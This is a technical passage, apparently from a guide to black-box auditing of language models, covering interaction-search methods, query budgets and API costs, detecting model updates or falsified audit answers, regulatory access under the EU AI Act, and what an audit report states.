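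The definition of manipulation-proofness carries over if 𝓗 is the set of functions within the limits on s and d. If only one function with at most 50 interactions of up to three sentences each fits the answers to the masked queries, the provider can't switch to another such function without contradicting an earlier answer. Yadav and colleagues make the same point about audits that leave only one possible model. Exact recovery is therefore manipulation-proof without extra queries, but only if the new model also stays within the limits.

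If the provider changes the model's output f by 1 on a single mask that the auditor never sent, the Möbius coefficient of every set that includes all the sentences kept by that mask also changes by 1. In a document of 100 sentences, each Fourier coefficient changes by only 2^−100. A list of parity terms (Fourier) is therefore much less sensitive to isolated changes than a list of AND terms (Möbius).

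Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2024) connect the two kinds of audit in *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* by finding a model's large Fourier coefficients and calculating its fairness and robustness from them. Their search uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which splits groups of coefficients much as FASMT does, but measures each group by its sum of squares, so coefficients with opposite signs can't cancel. Estimating a fairness gap takes on the order of 1/ε² queries, ignoring logarithmic factors.

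They also prove that their estimate of the gap is manipulation-proof when the provider changes half of the Fourier coefficients, or 2^(n−1) of them. This is probably because the gap depends only on sets that include the protected attribute. The result helps an interaction auditor little, since the gap can stay the same while half of the coefficients change.

### Model updates during and after the audit

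Providers also change models without meaning to deceive anyone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that hourly checks of 189 model endpoints from ten providers, over more than four months, found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

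If all the checks ran for the full four months, this is about one change per endpoint every 20 months. A one-hour audit is unlikely to overlap with a change. PASMT, run as 40 daily batches, would have about a 6 percent chance of overlapping with one.

An update especially harms adaptive searches because they subtract old results from new answers. In the earlier example with eight features, suppose an update raises the weight of feature 7 from 2 to 3 after the sixth query. The seventh query then returns 8 instead of 7. When the auditor subtracts the old weight, the bin for interactions that involve feature 1 or 2 gets a sum of −1 instead of 0. FASMT would then search that bin for an interaction that doesn't exist.

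To detect updates, the auditor can send the same control queries at the start, at intervals and at the end. Because answers vary randomly between calls, the auditor should compare several answers to each control. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) introduces B3IT, a method for interfaces that return only text. It finds inputs for which even a tiny change to the model greatly alters the distribution of outputs. B3IT costs a thirtieth as much as the next best method with the same access, but its high sensitivity depends on a low temperature, which some current models don't let users set. The controls should include masked versions of the audited document, because an update might change the model's answers on that document but not on general test questions.

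The auditor can also ask the provider to keep one version available and unchanged, though a version name alone doesn't prove that the provider has done so. If the model has open weights, the auditor can run a genuine copy and compare its answers with the provider's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does this with queries that avoid a detectable pattern. If the model is closed, a trusted third party could hold a copy and answer the auditor's queries, as Yadav and colleagues suggest. The provider could also use zero-knowledge proofs to prove facts about the model without revealing it, but these can require heavy computation.

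A fairness finding may still hold after the provider updates the model. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) characterizes the updates that leave the audited property unchanged, using a complexity measure weaker than VC dimension. A list of interactions is probably less likely to hold, since even rewording a prompt template changed most of the strong interactions that Qin and colleagues measured. The auditor should treat the list as specific to one version and repeat the audit after an update.

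### Masked queries that a provider can recognize

A provider could treat audit queries differently because a document with 50 of its 100 sentences replaced by placeholders looks unlike ordinary traffic, and so does a run of thousands of versions of the same document. The auditor can make masked inputs less conspicuous by replacing hidden sentences with natural ones of similar length on neutral subjects. This may also reduce missingness bias, but the replacements add content of their own, so the auditor should repeat some masks with different replacements.

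The auditor can also spread the masks among ordinary requests. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out that a platform can manipulate an audit more easily if it sees every query before answering. Sending all the masks in one batch therefore makes manipulation easier, although it is otherwise the best protection against updates. A reasonable compromise is to fix the masks in advance, shuffle them and send them in small groups over a few hours, with controls in each group.

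Controls can expose false answers as well as updates if the auditor already knows the right answers, for example from earlier queries through an ordinary account. Suppose an audit of N queries includes c controls, the provider falsifies m answers, and each control has a probability q of going unrecognized. In their 2026 paper, Godinot and colleagues give the chance of catching the provider as

$$1-\left(1-\frac{qm}{N}\right)^c.$$

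Small fairness gaps are easy to hide. If an audit splits 400 queries equally between two groups, the provider can hide a gap of 0.01 by changing two answers. An auditor using 50 control queries that the provider didn't recognize would detect this only 22 percent of the time.

Interactions are harder to hide. To remove an interaction among three sentences from 5,315 random half-masks, the provider would have to change about 664 answers, one for each mask that keeps all three. If answers are repeatable, the auditor would detect this 95 percent of the time with 23 controls that the provider doesn't recognize, or with 47 if the provider recognizes half of them. But if the provider had already falsified the control answers when the auditor first collected them, the later answers would match them and the auditor would miss the falsification. The auditor should therefore collect the first answers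 well before the audit, using natural replacements.

Godinot and colleagues propose a stronger protection for audits in which the provider has to cooperate. The provider answers many more queries than the auditor needs. The auditor fetches only the relevant answers using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading database entries without revealing which ones. Because the provider doesn't know which answers the auditor reads, it has to falsify many more of them to be confident of passing. The provider can also send the auditor a digest of all its answers beforehand, so that any later change to them would be detectable.

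For an interaction audit, the larger set could contain masked versions of many loan files, even though the auditor studies only a few of those files. The provider would still know that it was answering masked inputs, but not which files or sentences the auditor was investigating. Whether an auditor can demand answers to the larger set depends on their legal rights of access.

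## Planning an external audit within a fixed budget

To plan an audit from the query counts in the earlier sections, the auditor needs to know the price of a query, the number of documents to audit, and the kind of answer the interface returns. The table lists the counts for the running example of 100 sentences and 50 interactions. The formulas for FASMT and PASMT leave out constant factors, so the third column gives the worst-case totals calculated earlier. For ProxySPEX and SPEX, it gives counts based on budgets that researchers have used on language models.

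| Method | Formula | Queries to plan for | Rounds | Main assumptions | Tolerance of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any (lower bound) | 62 | – | any | exact answers | none |
| FASMT | 759 | 914 | up to 914 | at most three sentences per interaction, no canceling effects | low |
| PASMT | 2,990 | 1,764 | 40 | same as FASMT | low |
| ProxySPEX | 1,329–5,315 | 1,329–5,315 | 1 | large interactions come with their subsets | moderate |
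| SPEX | 25,500 | 31,488 | 1 | few large parity terms | high |

For a language model that returns log-probabilities, ProxySPEX is a better starting point than FASMT because Butler and colleagues have tested it on language models with documents of this length. However, it may need nearly six times as many queries as FASMT.

### What the calls cost

Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates that a token is about 0.75 English words, so 100 sentences of 19 words make about 2,500 tokens. Hiding half the sentences leaves about 1,250 tokens, and the question, instructions and placeholders bring a typical query to about 1,500. At that length, 5,315 queries use about 8 million input tokens. SPEX uses 38 million input tokens by its formula and 47 million in practice.

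A model that reasons before answering also produces output tokens, which cost more than input tokens. Google Cloud charges the same rate for reasoning as for the answer, and the table below assumes that the other providers do too. The table allows 500 output tokens per call for the reasoning models.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon has cost $4 and $20 since a promotion ended on November 30, 2026. GPT-6.1 Terra costs $0.50 and $2.50 under Flex, a discounted service that OpenAI is winding down.

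| Calls | GPT-6.1 Terra, reasoning off | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 914 (FASMT) | $0.69 | $15 | $29 |
| 1,764 (PASMT) | $1.33 | $28 | $56 |
| 5,315 (ProxySPEX) | $4 | $85 | $170 |
| 31,488 (SPEX) | $24 | $504 | $1,008 |
| 220,000 (random masks, text only) | $166 | $3,520 | $7,040 |

The last row is the earlier estimate for an auditor who can only sample text and wants to find most of the 50 interactions. At the highest prices, that audit costs about 300 times as much as running SPEX on Terra with log-probabilities, because it needs seven times as many calls and each call costs 43 times as much.

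Different models share few of their interactions on the same prompt, so an auditor can't avoid this cost by auditing a cheaper model instead. But for $4, the auditor can use a cheaper model to test the scripts, the placeholder and the planted interactions before paying for calls to the real target.

### Discounts, caching and spending caps

Anthropic's batch service halves the price of input and output tokens, so a ProxySPEX audit of Fable 5.2 would cost $85 instead of $170. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company gives the same discount for that model.

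OpenAI also offers 30 percent off for background requests that finish within two hours, and 40 percent off for those that finish within eight. PASMT on Terra costs about $2.65 at standard rates, so the two-hour service would save about 80 cents. But at up to two hours each, 40 rounds could take more than three days, and the provider might update the model during that time.

Caching saves money when many prompts start with the same text. Fable 5.2 charges $0.20 per million tokens for cached input, a fortieth of the normal price. Caching saves little on randomly masked documents, because two masked versions usually differ within the first few sentences. It saves much more when a long fixed text comes first. If 10,000 tokens of case history precede the 100 sentences, sending that history 5,315 times costs $425 without caching and about $11 with it. Moving the fixed text to the front just to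 save money is risky, because the new order could change the interactions.

Cheap repeated calls also weaken the earlier advice to prefer new masks. If the service caches prompts as short as 1,500 tokens, a repeated call to Fable 5.2 costs about 2 cents instead of 3.2. In the earlier example with sampled answers, two calls per mask are then about as good as one for the same money. For a model with the same prices that answers in a few tokens without reasoning, making about a dozen calls per mask would cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy by more than half.

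The spending cap may stop an audit before the rate limit does. On the lowest of its three standard tiers, Anthropic allows Fable 5.2 customers 100,000 output tokens per minute, enough for 200 queries with 500 output tokens each. At that rate, a ProxySPEX audit takes 27 minutes. But that tier also caps spending at $500 a month, enough to audit two documents at standard prices or five in batches. The next tier's cap is $1,000, and the highest tier's is $200,000. New customers may start below all of these tiers, so an auditor should open the account well before the audit.

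Providers also set different batch limits. Anthropic accepts up to 100,000 requests in one batch, so all the SPEX masks fit. OpenAI limits the number of tokens waiting in the queue. On the lowest tier for GPT-6 Astra, that limit is 3 million tokens, or about 2,000 masked documents, so even ProxySPEX would need three batches.

### More documents or deeper searches

Using ProxySPEX to search the 299 files in the earlier example would cost about $1,200 on Terra with Flex and $25,000 on Fable 5.2 in batches. With SPEX, the Fable cost would be about $150,000.

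Suppose an interaction occurs in a share r of all files, and the search finds it with probability q when it is present. An audit of m randomly chosen files then has a

$$1-(1-rq)^m$$

chance of finding it at least once. With 500,000 queries, an auditor could search 94 files with 5,315 queries each or 376 files with 1,329 each. If the deeper search finds 80 percent of such interactions and the shallower one finds 50 percent, the chances of detecting an interaction that occurs in 1 percent of files are 53 and 85 percent. If the shallower search finds only 10 percent, its chance falls to 31 percent. Because it covers four times as many files, it is the better choice unless it finds less than about a quarter as many interactions per file.

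The auditor can measure both detection rates before committing the budget. The auditor runs the deeper search on a few files, plants known interactions in the answers, and then repeats the analysis with a random quarter of the masks. Repeating the analysis takes no extra queries.

When the audit concerns one person's rejected application, the auditor should spend the whole budget on that file and on checking the result.

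An auditor who wants to make claims about a model in general can often save money by searching a few files and testing the findings on many. Suppose the auditor has 100,000 queries and a large set of loan files with the same fields. A search with 5,315 masks, another 1,000 masks to measure R², and a test of ten triples take 6,386 queries per file. Doing this for twelve files takes 76,632 queries, which leaves enough to test ten triples in each of 329 other files, at 71 queries per file. The plan costs about $87 on Terra with Flex.

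The 329 files must be a new random sample, because the auditor chose the triples for their strong effects in the first twelve files. A triple that shows no joint effect in any of the 329 meets the earlier standard of 299 clean files for a claim about the model in general, provided that the test reliably detects effects of the relevant size.

### From documents to sentences to words

An auditor can reduce the number of features by first hiding large pieces of the input, then dividing only the important ones. Kang and colleagues cite methods by Enouen and colleagues and by Paes and colleagues that start with paragraphs and move to sentences or words. Those methods score features separately, but the same approach can guide a search for interactions.

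Suppose a prompt contains ten documents of ten sentences each, with 19 words per sentence. Searching all 1,900 words at once with the largest ProxySPEX budget, 8n log₂ n, takes about 165,600 queries. The auditor could instead work in three stages:

| Stage | Features | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| ten documents | 10 | 1,024 (every mask) |
| sentences of three important documents | 30 | 1,178 |
| words of four important sentences | 76 | 3,799 |
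| total | | 6,001 |

That is about 28 times fewer queries. The reduction depends on how concentrated the interactions are. In the running example, most sentences matter, so every document would matter too, and the first stage would eliminate nothing.

The first stage can also eliminate the wrong documents. When the auditor hides whole documents, the Möbius coefficient for a group G of documents is

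$$M_{\text{coarse}}(G)=\sum_{T\ \text{touches exactly}\ G}M(T),$$

where T runs over the sets of sentences that include at least one sentence from each document in G and none from any other. Effects inside these sums can cancel, as they can in FASMT's bins. Suppose "never" and "fails" each lower a score by 1 but together add 2. Hiding the whole phrase changes nothing, so the auditor drops it, although hiding either word alone would lower the score by 1.

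Errors also compound. If the first stage keeps each important document with 95 percent probability, independently of the others, it keeps all three documents in a three-way interaction with only 86 percent probability.

The auditor can catch some of these mistakes by keeping the important sentences, hiding random subsets of the eliminated ones, and checking that the output stays the same for 59 such masks, as in the test for an approximate certificate. Outside this check, the eliminated text should stay in the prompt during the later stages, because removing it would increase missingness bias and give the model a different document.

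### Choosing a design

The auditor should choose a design only after the pilot, because the pilot may show that the document needs different features. The choice then depends mainly on the budget per document and the kind of answer the auditor needs.

| Queries per document | Log-probabilities or other numbers | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| hundreds | the 400-query pilot, or all 256 masks of eight sections | binary splitting with repeated calls, for single sentences |
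| thousands | ProxySPEX, with 1,000 extra masks for checking | ProxySPEX, for the strongest interactions only |
| tens of thousands | a second ProxySPEX run, or SPEX if hierarchy is doubtful | random masks over 10 to 20 sections |

FASMT and PASMT are worth trying when the model's answers are exact and repeatable, as they may be for a conventional credit-scoring program that returns a score. With a few thousand queries per document, they could recover every interaction if no effects cancel each other out.

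An audit with a budget of thousands of queries finds much less when the model returns only text. With 5,000 sampled answers, chance alone can make some triple among 100 sentences appear to change the probability of the answer by about 0.28. With 50,000 answers, that apparent change falls to about 0.09. Weaker interactions found in a full search are probably noise.

If binary splitting finds about five relevant sentences, the auditor can send all 32 masks of those sentences many times. With a budget of a few thousand text answers, this is better than searching the whole document, unless the relevant sentences are redundant or more than about ten of them matter.

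### Who gets more than an ordinary account

Most outside auditors use the same interface as paying customers, but European law can provide much more access. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance if the information it requested from the provider is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, for example after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other means, including source code (European Commission, *Article 92*). A provider that refuses can face a fine.

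Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the access can include model weights, the hosting infrastructure, and tools to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can also set a minimum speed and number of requests, so a rate limit would not necessarily rule out SPEX. If necessary, it can require the provider to turn off logs that would record the evaluation, making it harder for the provider to learn what the auditor is testing. The regulation entered into force on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

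The Commission chooses experts through an open call, from a standing list or by direct appointment from the scientific panel. It can also use the EU's ordinary procurement rules. When it assesses independence, it considers shared ownership, staff and resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. An audit firm that recently worked for an AI company may therefore struggle to qualify. Article 92 doesn't give journalists, customers or academics a right of their own to this access.

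Companies run some access programs themselves. Anthropic lets security and life science teams apply for adjusted safeguards, which could help an auditor whose documents trigger refusals. OpenAI offers specialized cybersecurity and life science models through "Trusted Access". Neither company promises log-probabilities or weights in its description of these programs. Anthropic also says discounts may be available for academic research. OpenAI charges 10 percent more for endpoints approved under FedRAMP, the US government's security program for cloud services.

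The provider's terms of use can also limit an audit. An auditor should check whether they forbid automated testing, reverse engineering or training other models on the outputs. ProxySPEX fits trees to the model's outputs, so a provider might argue that the last restriction covers it. Getting written permission is safest, but asking for it alerts the provider that an audit is coming.

Privacy rules may prevent an auditor from using some documents. Anthropic keeps Fable prompts and responses for 30 days by default, though eligible customers can arrange for zero retention. An auditor with real medical records or loan files should settle whether they can be sent, and under what retention terms, before sending the first query.

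### Whether queries are enough

The case for query access is that queries directly measure how a model's output depends on its input, which is what an interaction audit studies. They test the deployed system, including any filters around the model. Another customer can repeat the test, and the provider doesn't have to reveal the model's weights. Butler and colleagues describe this kind of analysis as a precursor and complement to studying a model's internal workings. It finds which combinations of inputs matter, and internal methods then examine how the model uses them.

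One argument against relying on black-box access is that providers of flexible models can manipulate the audit, as Godinot and colleagues found. Internal access also improves the measurements. An auditor with the weights can run a fixed copy, calculate log-probabilities without sampling, and hide text in the attention mask instead of using placeholders. The auditor can also treat parts of the model as features, as Butler and colleagues did with attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Using ProxySPEX, they found interactions that let them remove more heads than a lasso on single heads did.

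An auditor who has the weights still has to confirm that the provider deploys the same model. The European rules require access appropriate to the purpose of each evaluation. An auditor looking for interactions in given documents could get much of the benefit of the weights from intermediate access: log-probabilities for a fixed answer, a fixed model version, and control over reasoning. This would avoid most of the 220,000 calls per document. The case for internal access is stronger when the audit investigates hidden rules or deliberate deception.

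### What the audit report should state

A reader can't judge a list of interactions without knowing how the auditor produced it. The report should state:

- the model version, the dates of the first and last queries, the reasoning and temperature settings, and whether another model could have answered refused requests;
- the full prompt template, how the auditor divided the input into features, what replaced hidden text, and the value function;
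- the search method, the limit on interaction size, and the number of queries planned, sent, repeated, refused and dropped;
- each interaction's size and estimated error, and whether it is an AND, OR or parity term;
- R² on new masks, the share of features those masks kept, and the predicted and actual outputs for the complete document;
- the sizes of the planted interactions and the share that the method found;
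- how the auditor chose the documents, and which of them served to select interactions for later tests;
- what the provider knew about the audit, who paid for it, and any contracts between the auditor and an AI provider in the previous 12 months.

The auditor should also publish the masks and raw answers where privacy and the contract allow, so that others can fit a different model without paying for the queries again.

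A negative finding needs the same detail. An auditor might write, "We tested postcode, income and employment in 329 randomly chosen loan files, using one fixed model version. We found no joint effect above 0.5 in log-odds. The same test detected 95 percent of planted effects of that size." A reader can check each part of that statement, but can't check the claim that "the model doesn't combine postcode with income".
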